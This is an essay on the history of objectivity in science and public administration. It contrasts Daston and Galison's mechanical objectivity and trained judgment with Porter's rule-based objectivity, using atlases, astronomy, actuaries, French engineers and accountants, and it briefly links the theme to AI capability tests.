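# Mechanical objectivity and trained judgment: from scientific measurement to AI capability tests

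## Objectivity, rules and expert judgment: the basic distinctions

Mechanical objectivity and trained judgment are two ways of making a finding credible to people who had no part in it. Mechanical objectivity relies on a machine or an explicit rule, so the observer's will has little effect on the result. Trained judgment relies on someone who has learned through long practice to interpret records and could not fully explain that skill in writing. Historians of science have developed both ideas since the 1990s, in studies of scientific images and of the numbers that public offices use.

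Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest film for half a minute and reports a small tumour behind the heart. A bank clerk looks up a loan applicant's income, age and years in the present job in a scoring table, adds the points, gets 14, and refuses the loan because the bank requires 20. A stranger who doubts the clerk can redo the sum from the same form and table and will also get 14. The stranger needs to know only whether the clerk can copy and add. The radiologist has no sum that others can redo, so a stranger who doubts her has to ask where she trained, how often her earlier reports proved right, and whether a colleague with the same film would see the same shadow.

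People who assess AI systems face a similar choice between scores and expert opinion. A capability test is a set of tasks that evaluators give an AI model to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. They usually report the result as a score. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

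### Three ideals in the making of scientific images

The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison drew their account from scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that teach members of a field what its objects look like. An atlas maker has to choose what to show before showing it accurately, since no two skeletons or leaves are alike and a book has room for only a few. In *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), Daston and Galison traced two ways of handling this problem, truth to nature and mechanical objectivity. In their book *Objectivity* (2007), they named trained judgment as a separate ideal alongside these two.

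Truth-to-nature is the eighteenth-century ideal of depicting the underlying type of a thing, which an expert chooses and perfects, rather than an individual specimen. In a chapter of *Objectivity in Science*, edited by Padovani, Richardson and Tsou (2015), Galison gives the example of a drawing that shows the human skeleton in its perfection, even if the specimen on the table has a cracked rib. Atlas makers then considered this judgment the chief merit of their work. Goethe even regarded it as a safeguard, because he distrusted single observations. He wrote that any one observation depends on the observer's mood, the light, the weather and the handling of the object, so a researcher had to compare a series of them to separate the phenomenon from what was accidental. Later scientists would have called the resulting type subjective.

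Mechanical objectivity, in Daston and Galison's sense, is the ideal of removing the scientist's will from a picture by recording it automatically. It took shape in the middle of the nineteenth century. Dictionaries of the major European languages added the modern sense of "objectivity" only around 1850, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Scientists of that period began to see their own theories, taste and wish for tidy specimens as the main threat to a faithful image. They turned to photographs, tracings and self-recording instruments because they reasoned that a device has no theories that could bias the image.

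Daston and Galison describe mechanical objectivity as a moral programme as well as a reliance on machines. The scientist had to refrain from improving the picture even where he believed he knew better. In the 1850s the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke, whom Galison discusses in the volume by Padovani and colleagues, published drawings of crystals as he saw them through his microscope. He included yellowed edges and distorted corners although he knew that the optics and the sample had produced them. Funke drew by hand, but his atlas belongs to the history of mechanical objectivity because he refrained from correcting what he saw, even though this made his drawings somewhat less accurate about the crystals themselves.

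Trained judgment is the skilled interpretation of records by people who learned it through practice and cannot fully state it as rules. It addressed problems that automatic recording had not solved. According to an American Scientist review of the 2007 book, by the end of the nineteenth century it had begun to seem impossible to keep observers' individual traits entirely out of their findings. Machines also produced images that laypeople could not read. Rudolf Grashey, a German author of X-ray atlases in the early twentieth century, had to warn his readers that some parts of the body leave no trace on the plate and that some traces match nothing an anatomist can find. A small shift of the tube or the patient can make contours vanish or appear.

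Grashey found it harder to draw the line between health and disease. Healthy bones vary a great deal, and because he had committed himself to images of individuals, he could not print one ideal bone and call every departure from it an illness. He printed many images, including rare but harmless oddities, and left readers to learn how far the normal extends. Daston and Galison see this as a transfer of responsibility from the atlas's maker to its user. According to its 1941 preface, an atlas of brain-wave recordings was meant to train the reader's eye until he arrived at diagnoses "from subjective criteria", a phrase that would have alarmed an atlas maker of the 1870s. In Galison's summary, the eighteenth-century ideal of truth-to-nature required a sage or genius who could see behind appearances, whereas trained judgment requires long and careful training but no special gift.

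Each ideal emerged at a particular time, and none has since disappeared. Galison writes in Padovani and colleagues that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it, and that truth-to-nature continues in some ways to the present. A hospital reading room can contain all three ideals: an anatomical diagram of a perfect chest (truth-to-nature), an unretouched film (mechanical objectivity), and a radiologist who has looked at thousands of such films (trained judgment). The ideals still conflict. A botanist who wants to show the typical leaf omits the caterpillar damage that a photographer who has renounced interpretation would keep. Daston and Galison think that the modern word "objectivity" combines several such components without reconciling them, and that this is why people use it in confused ways.

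### Rules, offices and distrust

Theodore Porter, a historian of statistics, uses "mechanical objectivity" in a different sense, to mean the ideal of removing personal will from a finding by following explicit rules. Its typical product is a number or an official decision. In the biography on his UCLA page, Porter describes quantitative objectivity as a form of standardisation, the use of rules to "confine and tame the personal and subjective". He argues that people submit to such rules because they lack the trust of others.

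Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, illustrates this with income tax. Nobody has discovered a formula for a just tax bill. If a government simply asked citizens for their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and on the good they had already done in other ways. The government could instead appoint experts to tell each person what to pay, and Porter allows that these "accountant-kings" might do a better job than the rules. But their assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Governments therefore rely on a tax code, which grows longer every year as accountants find loopholes and officials close them.

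The tax example is about discretion, the freedom of an expert or official to decide a case without a fixed rule. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people who may exercise discretion over matters of public interest. By that definition, a profession that must calculate by fixed rules is a weak one. He extends the argument to the sciences, where tacit skill works best in close-knit groups whose members can vouch for one another. A discipline with a large, suspicious or politically powerful audience needs methods that outsiders can inspect, so the demand for explicit rules of inference has usually come from less prestigious and more exposed fields, often the social sciences. Porter's evidence comes largely from historical cases, including actuaries, French state engineers and the US Army Corps of Engineers.

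He thinks following rules still requires judgment. Accountants, as he describes them, make many decisions that are hidden because their work looks like routine computation, and usually only other experts can tell whether someone has broken a rule. Following rules is a matter of degree. The bank clerk's rules also depend on judgment, because somebody at the bank had to decide how many points to give for a year in the same job, and the clerk has to decide whether seasonal work counts as a job.

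Because both accounts use the same phrase, readers often treat them as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* does so in its section on measurement, using the example of the Nixon administration's decision to tie social security payments to the consumer price index, which made increases automatic and took them out of party bargaining. The entry applies Daston and Galison's term to this policy, quotes a passage of theirs about pictures, and then presents Porter as pursuing the same line of thought. The policy fits Porter's account very well but has little to do with Daston and Galison's, since it involves no image and no scientist struggling with his own inclinations.

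The clearest difference is this inward struggle. In 1877 the German physician Rudolf Virchow told an assembly of scientists that he had worked on himself for thirty years and had still not entirely shed his subjective views (quoted by Galison in Padovani and colleagues). Virchow could have made that effort alone, whereas Porter's official needs a rulebook only as a defense against other people's suspicion and rarely adopts one by choice.

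The two accounts also differ over what the scientist or official is trying to remove. Daston and Galison say that mechanical objectivity was directed at judgment, system-building and aesthetic preference, to which every scientist is prone, and not at personal idiosyncrasies. Daston's *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective* uses a separate term, aperspectival objectivity, for the removal of those idiosyncrasies. Porter's rules are largely meant to keep the outcome from depending on which official handles the file, so in that respect they are closer to aperspectival objectivity than to Funke's restraint.

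The two accounts partly overlap. Daston and Galison write about routines and procedural safeguards as well as cameras, and Porter grants that submission to rules can have a personal side. But evidence for one account does not support the other without further argument. For example, the spread of photography in anatomy cannot explain why a regulator wants a number, nor can a regulator's fear of critics explain why Funke drew the yellow edges.

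### True, impersonal and agreed

People use the word "objective" in at least three senses, which Porter distinguishes in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Absolute objectivity is knowledge of things as they really are. Mechanical objectivity means following rules, so that the result does not depend on who carries out the procedure. Disciplinary objectivity is credibility that rests on agreement among recognised members of an expert community. In his 1996 article, Porter sets truth aside at the outset and treats "objective" as the opposite of "subjective". He adds that in every scientific culture knowledge depends on agreement within some body of competent practitioners.

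Many measurements are impersonal without being a view from nowhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Eiffel Tower's height, 324 metres. The figure depends on a standard unit and on conventions for using instruments, but not on who does the measuring. If the unit and instrument are sound, the impersonal answer is also correct.

An unsound instrument can be just as impersonal as a sound one. Suppose a thermometer maker fills a glass tube with water, marks the level in melting ice as 0 and the level at the boiling point as 100, and divides the distance between them into a hundred equal steps. Everyone who reads the scale will report the same figure. But water expands much more per degree when it is hot than when it is cool. Based on the density of water, the thermometer will read only about 28 at a true 50 degrees, so even unbiased readers will all be wrong by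 about 22 degrees. An experienced cook who dipped in a finger and guessed 45 would be more accurate.

Early investigators of heat had a version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on the work of the historian Hasok Chang, mercury, air and water thermometers gave different readings between the two fixed points. Investigators could not find the faulty substance by comparing readings with a correct thermometer, because they did not know whether any thermometer was correct. They reasoned that thermometers of a reliable type should at least agree with each other, and air thermometers agreed best. The rule for reading the instrument therefore rested on an expert decision about what counted as a good instrument. This decision secured consistency but, on Chang's account, did not guarantee that the air thermometer came closest to the real temperature.

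Impersonal methods can also produce misleading results in company audits, where Porter remarks that perfectly legal accounts can be thoroughly misleading. Experts can also agree with each other and be wrong. A hundred radiologists who had all learned from the same faulty atlas would agree about a film and all miss the same tumour, while a lone dissenter with an odd hunch might be right but unable to convince anyone.

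Impersonal rules still have value when they give the wrong answer. The applicant with 14 points may be very likely to repay, and the bank's table may predict repayment poorly, but she can still verify that the clerk treated her as he would have treated anyone else with the same form. A patient has no comparable way to check a radiologist's judgment, however good the radiologist is.

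## How recording by machine displaced idealised drawing, 1740s to 1900s

A reader of an eighteenth-century anatomical atlas had to trust its author, who had chosen and altered the specimens, because the reader would never see the originals. Daston and Galison explain that readers accepted this because an atlas gave everyone in a field the same standard objects. Beginners learned from the plates what typical and diseased livers looked like, and could then compare notes with colleagues in other cities.

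Atlases also recorded what was rare or perishable. The French pathologist Jean Cruveilhier, who published an atlas of diseased organs between 1829 and 1835, pointed out that an anatomist who misses something in a healthy organ can examine twenty more, but a pathologist may never see the same lesion again. Specimens kept in alcohol changed shape and colour, and few people could see them in person.

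### Albinus's skeleton

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published his plates of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. He wanted the skeleton of a well-proportioned man of middle height, with bones that suggested both strength and agility, and he assumed a perfect skeleton would be male. He cleaned and reassembled the bones, propped them upright, and had a very thin man stand naked beside them so he could check the position of the hips, chest and collarbones.

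Albinus then set up two grids to keep his artist, Jan Wandelaar, from getting the proportions wrong. One stood four feet from the skeleton and the other forty, and Wandelaar worked from the point where their bars lined up. He copied what he saw, square by square, onto a plate ruled with matching lines. He had more freedom in the background, where one plate includes a young rhinoceros.

Once Albinus had an exact drawing, he changed it. Parts of the chosen skeleton were "less compleat than one could wish", so he had them mended in the figure, as a portrait painter leaves out a blemish in a handsome face. The printed plate therefore shows a more perfect skeleton than the real one. Daston and Galison argue that Albinus saw no contradiction in this, because he thought the perfect skeleton was as real as any individual one and that an anatomist could know it only by studying individuals in minute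 detail. The grids guarded against Wandelaar's errors, but nobody thought Albinus's own judgment needed a similar safeguard.

The English anatomist William Cheselden had worked in the same spirit in 1733. His artists used a camera obscura, a box that projects an image of the specimen for tracing, but Cheselden still chose the pose of every skeleton and often corrected the copperplate himself with the needle. Golinski (2008), reviewing Daston and Galison's book for American Scientist, adds that people at the time expected working artists to take direction from learned naturalists because they thought independent gentlemen were more likely than women or labourers to have the philosophical insight and taste needed to see the type behind the specimen.

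### Worthington's splashes

The English physicist Arthur Worthington made idealised drawings for almost twenty years before he had photographs to compare them with. In *The Splash of a Drop*, a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution in 1894, he traces the work back to a schoolboy at Rugby who had noticed that ink drops falling on smoked glass left fine, regular rings. Around 1876 Worthington decided to watch the drop itself as it landed. In ordinary light the stages of the splash blur together, because the eye still holds the image of one stage when the next arrives.

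Worthington therefore let the drop fall in near darkness and lit it with a single brief spark. An ivory ball, released at the same instant as the drop, struck a plate and set off the spark, so the height of the plate determined which stage of the splash he saw. If the ball fell one foot, lowering the plate by a quarter of an inch delayed the flash by about 0.0026 seconds. He drew the image that lingered in his eye, released another drop of the same size from the same height, and looked again. When he was satisfied with one stage, he lowered the plate and moved on to the next.

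One series of drawings follows a drop of mercury through thirty stages in about a twentieth of a second. Usually about 24 rays shoot out from the drop and join in pairs to form a ring with twelve lobes. The ring then contracts and the liquid rises in the middle, leaving a circle of small droplets around it.

The splashes Worthington saw were less tidy. He told his audience that a complete circle of droplets was rare, because the drop usually moved slightly sideways, and that he estimated the number of droplets from the half or quarter of the circle that survived. He had sometimes seen beautiful ripples on the mercury and left them out of the figures. When water fell into water, the number of rays varied between drops "in a somewhat puzzling manner".

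Worthington had a better reason for idealising than Albinus did. Calculation and experiment both supported the idea that surface tension makes a ring of liquid break up into evenly spaced drops, so he could treat a lopsided splash as a regular process that something had disturbed. But he still had to decide which features belonged to the splash and which to the disturbance.

Worthington ended the lecture by showing the first photographs, which he had just taken with his friend R. S. Cole. The splashes in them were less symmetrical than the ones he had drawn. When he went back to his original drawings, he found many irregular splashes that he had left out of the series because no irregularity ever recurred in the same form. The Public Domain Review's *The Splash of a Drop (1895)* quotes his conclusion that the observer's mind fills with "an ideal splash—an 'Auto-Splash'—whose perfection may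 never be actually realized". He had seen many of the irregularities, and much of the symmetry came from his later choice of which drawings to keep, although The Public Domain Review presents him as a man who no longer trusted his own eyes.

Worthington's photographs did not depend on his drawing, but he still had to put them in order. *A Study of Splashes* (Worthington, 1908) describes a spark that lasted less than three-millionths of a second and a camera left in complete darkness with its lens uncovered. Each plate recorded a different drop, so a series of photographs combines many splashes into one sequence, on the assumption that the same conditions always produce the same sequence.

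He could not make the conditions exactly the same. The drop clung slightly to the smoked cup that held it, wobbled as it fell, and hit the surface sometimes stretched and sometimes flattened. Even with every precaution, the timing could be wrong by up to two-thousandths of a second, as long as the gap between some of the earliest stages he printed.

Other choices affected what readers saw. Worthington writes that the Royal Society printed only a selection of the photographs, chosen to clarify technical points. The 1895 edition of the lecture showed some of the pictures as engravings, according to the Luminous-Lint catalogue entry *Engravings of Instantaneous Photographs of the Splash of a Drop of Water*. *Photography as Science*, a study of these experiments, argues that Worthington had to interpret the information on the plates to turn it into knowledge about splashes.

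### Why scientists wanted the camera

Daston and Galison argue that scientists valued photography mainly because it seemed to produce a picture without anyone's intervention, rather than because it was more accurate than drawing. Part of their evidence is chronological. Cheselden had an accurate mechanical aid in 1733 and felt no need to restrain his own judgment. William Hunter's atlas of the pregnant womb (1774) showed individual bodies, as he said, exactly as he had seen them. But Hunter preferred such portraits for their elegance, and he conceded that a figure combined from several bodies could be more precise. Photographs became common in medical atlases only after the 1870s, by which time opposition to ideal types had already begun. The camera therefore cannot have started the change, although it gave scientists a convenient way to act on it.

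For generations naturalists had distrusted their artists and supervised them, but by the 1860s some had begun to distrust themselves. The botanical illustrator Walter Fitch joked in 1869 that an artist who drew an odd orchid faithfully might upset some authority's favourite theory. In their 1875 atlas of the diseased eye, Hermann Pagenstecher and Carl Centus said they had tried to draw the object as it was, but admitted that their own ideas had often slipped into the picture.

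The best evidence comes from authors who gave up something useful to avoid intervening. Early photographs had no colour, were often blurred, and contained much detail that matched nobody else's specimen. Alexander Bruce published an atlas of the spinal cord in 1901 without lines or marks to show where the cells were, because he thought it better not to interfere with the plates. In 1927 the pathologist Erwin Christeller went further and left the torn edges of his tissue sections visible, because he felt obliged to show the limits of the technique. He granted that drawings had many advantages, but he considered photographs far superior as proof. Galison (2015) writes that the ambition to hold oneself back could conflict with accuracy, and even with truth.

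Much of this evidence comes from prefaces, in which authors recommend their own books. Bruce, for example, promised readers accuracy and unaltered plates in the same sentence. A preface is better evidence of what an author expected readers to admire than of why he used a camera. Christeller's choice is the clearest example, but he made it decades after the change it is meant to illustrate. Funke's crystal images, from the 1850s, fit the period better.

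Even authors who were sincere about restraint had to exercise judgment somewhere. The German anatomist Johannes Sobotta realised in 1902 that a completely precise picture of a tissue sample would include every accidental flaw in the preparation. For some figures he cut up photographs of two or three preparations, joined the pieces into a mosaic, and required the draughtsman to follow it. He assured readers that this left the draughtsman no opportunity for subjective changes, but Sobotta had used his own judgment in choosing the pieces.

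Francis Galton tried to produce the typical face of a group mechanically. In 1878 he exposed a single photographic plate to a series of portraits in turn, so that the features common to a group, such as violent robbers, would reinforce each other and the individual ones would fade. He praised the method for its mechanical precision, but somebody still had to decide whose portraits belonged in the group and how long to expose each one.

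Around 1900, American surgeons feared that patients would use X-rays against them in malpractice suits, because judges and juries tended to believe that a photograph shows only what exists. The surgeons knew that an operator could exaggerate a deformity by how he fastened the plate and made the exposure. One New York doctor wanted witnesses to swear to the exact position of the patient and the apparatus. The American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read X-rays themselves, so that they would not depend on someone else's interpretation.

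### The personal equation in astronomy

Astronomers could express the observer's influence as a number. To fix a star's position, an observer recorded when it crossed a thin wire in a telescope's eyepiece. In the eighteenth century he did this by eye and ear. He counted the ticks of a clock, noted where the star stood at the ticks just before and just after it crossed the wire, and estimated the time of crossing to a tenth of a second.

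Throughout 1794, David Kinnebrook, assistant to the Astronomer Royal Nevil Maskelyne at Greenwich, recorded times that agreed with Maskelyne's. From August 1795 he recorded stars crossing the telescope's wire about half a second later than Maskelyne did, and by January 1796 the difference had grown to eight-tenths of a second. An error of that size shifts a star's position by 12 seconds of arc, or a calculated longitude by about 370 metres at the equator. Maskelyne called Kinnebrook diligent and useful in other respects, but dismissed him because he did not expect him to return to the right method. Maskelyne had no independent record of when the stars had crossed the wire, and he assumed that his own times were correct.

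Some twenty years later Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel, director of the Königsberg observatory, learned of the episode and wondered whether experienced astronomers also differed from each other. In the winter of 1820 to 1821 he and a visiting astronomer, Henrik Johan Walbeck, timed the same stars, and Bessel's times were about one second earlier on average. Both men were careful, and the difference persisted from star to star. Comparisons with other astronomers gave similar results and showed that the gap between two observers could change over the years. None of these comparisons could show which observer was right.

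Astronomers called this difference the personal equation, and observatories came to correct for it routinely. They measured how early or late each observer was compared with a standard observer and adjusted his times to match. From about 1850 they also used electrical recording. The observer pressed a key when the star reached the wire, and a pen or needle marked the moment on a moving sheet, next to marks for the beats of the clock. He no longer had to count ticks or estimate tenths of a second, and the differences between observers generally became smaller.

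Differences between observers remained, because each observer still had to decide when to press the key. The Greenwich astronomer Walter Maunder, whom Daston and Galison quote, explained in 1900 that an "eager, quick, impulsive man" habitually anticipates the contact, while a slow and sure one waits until he is certain. Maunder thought these habits steady enough to correct. To make the correction, someone had to choose the standard observer, decide how often to repeat the comparison, and judge whether a correction measured on bright stars also applied to faint ones.

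This history supports Porter's account of mechanical objectivity better than Daston and Galison's, because the correction was a rule aimed at personal idiosyncrasies. Daston and Galison themselves treat the personal equation as a routine way to control subordinates. An observer who tried to overcome his lateness would have done harm, because his correction figure would no longer have been accurate.

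### Objections to Daston and Galison's account

Golinski's main reservation is about Daston and Galison's choice of material. Physicists and social scientists also pursued objectivity by analysing data statistically, which he says historians have shown to be just as important as images. Daston and Galison, who never claimed to cover everything, say they chose atlases because people associated pictures so closely with facts, and because an atlas has to characterise its objects even when its author has renounced interpretation. That is a good reason to look for the conflict in atlases, but it also means that atlases may exaggerate how strongly scientists in general felt it, since a chemist who reported weights had less reason to worry about idealising them.

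Some examples also do not fit the account's periods. Hunter depicted individual bodies in 1774, Galton was still pursuing types in 1878, and Sobotta combined specimens in 1902. Daston and Galison's 1992 article anticipated part of this objection by describing the sequence of early atlases as a tendency and saying that several kinds of image coexisted. A chronology this loose is hard to refute with single counterexamples, so it is easier to test the account by looking at what authors felt they had to excuse. Albinus announced his corrections openly, whereas Sobotta accompanied his with assurances about procedure, and that difference fits the account well.

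Critics have also asked what the history leaves out by concentrating on the scientist's character. *Victorian Studies* published a forum on the book in 2008, to which Porter contributed. *Objectivity, Collective Sight, and Scientific Personae* (Tucker, 2008) added seeing as a collective activity to the same discussion. Porter's own work traces rules to outsiders who had the power to demand them, which suggests what a more political history would add.

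Daston and Galison's 1992 article gives a partial answer, arguing that scientists such as the physiologist Claude Bernard used their reputation for self-restraint to claim public authority. Bernard stressed the modesty of experimenters partly because critics accused science of a new dogmatism. This account treats politics mainly as a use scientists made of their restraint. It explains less about the institutions in which they worked, where rank could decide whose observation counted as the error. Kinnebrook lost his post over a discrepancy of eight-tenths of a second, while Bessel, who directed his own observatory, published a larger one as a discovery.

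## Actuaries, French engineers and accountants under pressure to follow rules

Bessel's position protected him when his times differed from another astronomer's. In some professions outside science, an expert's standing also affected whether he had to work by a fixed rule. British actuaries, French state engineers and American accountants all calculated for a living and argued that an expert had to interpret the results. In a review of Porter's *Trust in Numbers* and its reception, Hagendijk picks out the book's question of why American accountants failed to resist demands for explicit rules when British actuaries had succeeded.

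### The 1853 select committee on life insurance

An actuary works out what a life insurance company should charge and how much money it must hold to pay future claims. In 1844 Parliament let partners register an insurance company without showing that they had any particular amount of capital. Ten years later, according to the actuary Hendriks in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance*, about 200 life insurance companies were active and had insured lives for at least £150 million. He estimated that shareholders had paid an average of more than £100,000 into each company founded before 1844, but less than £10,000 into each one founded since. After he deducted what the companies should have been holding for policyholders, several of the newer ones had none of this money left.

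A weak life insurance company could look prosperous for many years. The risk of death rises with age, but companies charged the same premium every year, so policyholders paid more than their risk warranted when young and less when old. Hendriks explains that companies therefore had to save part of each early premium for later years, and that they might have to hold this money for eighty years. A careless company could spend it long before most claims arrived. By the 1850s there had been serious scandals, and Dickens had drawn on them in his fiction.

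In 1853 a select committee of the House of Commons asked actuaries how the government could tell whether a company was sound. The committee wanted a uniform public test of solvency that would compare what a company owned with what it owed. Experienced actuaries from reputable companies answered that no fixed procedure could do this. According to the blog Surfing Complexity, which quotes Porter's account at length, they thought soundness depended on judgment and discretion, and warned that state rules might produce "uniform errors". Another witness, Samuel Ingall, thought character was the best security for accurate reports. Ten years earlier, Charles Ansell had told a different committee he feared that the post of government actuary would go to a gifted mathematician fresh from university, "without any experience whatever".

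A uniform rule could produce uniform errors. Suppose, for example, that a company has promised to pay £100 on the death of each of 1,000 people, who owe no more premiums. To work out how much the company must hold today, its actuary needs a mortality table, which shows roughly when these people will die, and the rate of interest the money will earn until then. For simplicity, assume they all die in exactly 20 years. At 4 per cent interest the company needs £100,000 divided by 1.04 to the power of 20, or about £45,600. At 3 per cent it needs about £55,400.

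Suppose Parliament makes 20 years and 4 per cent the official assumptions, and three such companies hold £50,000 each. All of them pass the test with £4,400 to spare. But the first insures country clergymen who will live another 25 years, so it really needs only £37,500. The second insures publicans who will live another 15 years, so it needs £55,500 and will eventually run out of money. The third has customers with average lifespans, but its investments earn only 3 per cent, so it is also about £5,400 short. Parliament could choose more cautious assumptions, such as 15 years and 3 per cent, but the requirement would then be £64,200 and the clergymen's company would fail the test along with the others.

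*Babbage among the insurers*, a study of life insurance data in this period, explains that actuaries often computed mortality tables from company records but could also derive them from the census or clerical records. A table based on the whole population might not fit people who had passed an insurer's medical checks. Company records might fit better, but they were commercially valuable, and someone would have had to decide whose records to use in a public test.

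According to *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the actuaries also argued that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily, and they proposed that regulation should work through informal, private understandings. This fear was reasonable for a company whose policyholders might all stop paying at once, but it was also convenient for any company with something to hide.

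In August 1853 the committee recommended a separate law for insurance companies. It said that a new company should have at least £10,000 of paid-up capital, invested in government securities. Hendriks thought this much too weak. A company that had insured lives for £100,000 would need the same £10,000 as one that had insured them for ten million, so he suggested a sliding scale. He also pointed out that a company might buy government stock at 92 and have to sell it at 55 during a war, losing about 40 per cent of its guarantee. Any clerk could have checked whether a company held the £10,000, but he would have learned little about its solvency.

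Hendriks's complaint shows that actuaries did not oppose every rule. A minimum capital requirement left them free to choose their mortality tables and interest rates, so he could support a strict one without giving up any professional discretion. He also worked for the Globe, an established company that would benefit if small competitors found it harder to start.

Porter explains the actuaries' success by their standing as gentlemen. They were a small group with a reputation for learning, and they worked for boards of wealthy, well-connected directors. Ingall's remark about character would have meant little to listeners who doubted they could recognise a man of good character. But the committee had its own reasons to avoid strict regulation. In a passage that Hendriks quotes, it praised insurance companies as useful and wanted "no check or impediment" to their growth unless public security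 absolutely required one. The actuaries' evidence suited members who were already reluctant to interfere, so it is hard to tell how much the actuaries' standing contributed.

### Dupuit and the engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées

The Corps des Ponts et Chaussées was the body of engineers who planned roads, bridges and canals for the French state. One of its members, Jules Dupuit, published a method for measuring the utility of public works in 1844. Earlier engineers had estimated the benefit of a canal by multiplying the saving per ton by the total tons it carried. Dupuit objected that some of this traffic existed only because transport had become cheap. If the price of moving a ton of stone falls from 15 francs to 5, a builder who would have paid at most 6 francs starts sending stone and gains 1 franc per ton, but an engineer using the old method would count a gain of 10.

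Dupuit therefore measured the utility of a journey by the most that the user would pay for it. The user's gain is this maximum minus the price. If people would cross a free footbridge 1,000 times a day, and each centime of toll would reduce that number by 50, nobody would cross at 20 centimes. The free bridge would then give its users a utility of 100 francs a day, which is half of 1,000 crossings times 20 centimes.

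With a toll of 5 centimes there are 750 crossings. The owner collects 37.50 francs, the users keep 56.25 francs of utility, and the remaining 6.25 francs is lost because 250 crossings no longer take place. With a toll of 10 centimes the owner collects 50 francs, the users keep 25, and 25 francs is lost. Doubling the toll quadruples the loss. In general, if each centime deters *b* crossings, a toll of *t* centimes destroys ½*bt*² centimes of utility. Dupuit likewise concluded that the loss grows with the square of the charge.

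No single toll can raise more than 50 francs a day from this bridge. If interest and upkeep cost 70 francs a day, a private company would lose money on it, but a free bridge would be worth 100 francs a day to the public. Dupuit's calculation gives the state a reason to build the bridge even though no investor would want to.

But the calculation depends on how many people would cross at every possible toll, and an engineer could usually observe only how many crossed at the toll charged. Before a bridge was built, he could not observe even that, so he had to estimate future traffic from the size of nearby towns, the state of other roads and his experience of similar projects. He also had to decide whether to count benefits that were hard to price, such as the faster movement of troops. Two competent engineers could therefore apply Dupuit's definition correctly and still disagree about whether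 to build the bridge.

French engineers used such figures to compare routes and argue about tolls, but kept the right to decide how much weight the figures deserved. They did not do this for lack of mathematical skill. Hagendijk writes that they, like the British actuaries, were under pressure to turn expert judgments into rules that could be applied "objectively". According to Hagendijk, Porter explains their success by their position as a professional elite firmly integrated into the centralised French state.

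Their schooling helped create that elite. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, traces competitive entry to a public examination for military engineers that Vauban set up in 1690. A permanent school opened in Paris in 1747 and later became the École des Ponts et Chaussées. Its engineers could expect prestigious, well-paid posts in the civil service. *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*, a study of these engineers in the early nineteenth century, adds that the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, gave the engineering corps the unity and collective identity they had lacked.

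Dupuit attended both schools, as did many of the colleagues who might have criticised his work. An engineer in this position did not have to attract clients or win elections, and he could expect senior members of his own corps to review his plans. They might reject his traffic estimate, but they had made such estimates themselves. The engineers' credibility rested on what Porter calls disciplinary objectivity. The US Army Corps of Engineers had much less of this protection, because powerful rivals could attack its figures in Congress.

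The French engineers' freedom had limits. Surfing Complexity groups them with the American army engineers as officials whose judgment politicians would not simply accept, and mentions decisions about which railway projects to fund. This account is less favourable than Hagendijk's summary, but both can be right, since a corps may control how its members reason about a railway line and still be unable to stop a minister from building one to benefit his supporters.

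### American accountants after the crash of 1929

Prominent American accountants made much the same case for discretion as the British actuaries. In the 1920s and 1930s, according to Porter, they argued that figures alone are never enough for investors and are often misleading, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would be better off relying on professional judgment. Their opponents were government regulators who wanted every company to report its affairs in standard categories.

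The stock market crash of 1929 ruined many investors and made company accounts a political issue. In 1934 Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency with authority over the accounts of companies listed on stock exchanges. Porter writes that the regulators feared that, without standardisation, investors would lose confidence in accounts. The accountants set up their own standards board so that the commission would not dictate everything to them. The profession thus kept some control over the rules, but individual accountants lost much of their freedom to depart from them.

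One of the main rules required companies to record property at the price they had paid, with deductions for wear, instead of at their directors' estimate of its worth. This stopped directors from raising the value of a factory on paper to make the company's shares look attractive. But some accountants disliked the standards even when their own institute issued them. Surfing Complexity quotes Walter Wilcox, who objected in 1941 that cost "is not a simple fact, but is a very elusive concept" and that cost figures give a false impression of accuracy.

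Suppose two companies own identical warehouses on the same street. One paid $200,000 in 1928 and the other paid $80,000 in 1933, when prices were low. Ignoring wear, the values in their 1935 accounts will differ by $120,000, although a buyer would pay the same for either building. An accountant who knew the street could have told investors that the two were worth the same. The rule requires him to report the purchase prices instead, which anyone can check against the deeds.

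This gave investors a form of comparability, because they knew that both companies had followed the same procedure and that neither could pick a flattering figure. But equal figures did not necessarily mean equal wealth, and an investor who concluded that the first company was richer would have been misled by two honest sets of accounts. The standard made the accounts fit each firm less closely, and left out facts that the accountant knew but had no place to record.

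Rules also protected accountants. Porter points out that it would be awkward for an auditor to announce that his own client was close to bankruptcy despite a healthy balance sheet. If he praised a company that later failed, investors might sue him. An accountant could defend himself by showing that he had followed the standard rules. Porter describes the accountants as sacrificing their judgment to uniform regulation and public accountability, which fits the protests of the profession's leaders, but an ordinary auditor worried about lawsuits may have been relieved to give it up.

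### Why the accountants lost

Porter's explanation is that the accountants were in a weak and exposed position, and that courts and regulators did not trust them to interpret the numbers. British actuaries had the standing of gentlemen and French engineers the standing of high state officials, but American accountants had only modest prestige. After 1929 they were also easy to suspect because the companies they audited paid their fees.

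The accountants also faced much closer scrutiny. The actuaries had to satisfy a parliamentary committee that met for a limited time and depended on them for technical advice. The French engineers answered mainly to superiors from their own corps. The accountants faced the Securities and Exchange Commission, a permanent agency with legal powers, and a large public of shareholders who had lost money. Most of these shareholders could not confidently read a balance sheet, so they had little basis for judging whether an accountant had interpreted it well.

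The size of each community affected how far its members could vouch for one another. With some 200 life offices in the country, a leading actuary could know most of the others by reputation. The French engineers had attended the same few schools and followed the same career. American accountants were far more numerous and spread across a large country, so a shareholder in Ohio had no reason to know whether an auditor in New York was careful. A common rulebook gave such people something to rely on in place of personal acquaintance.

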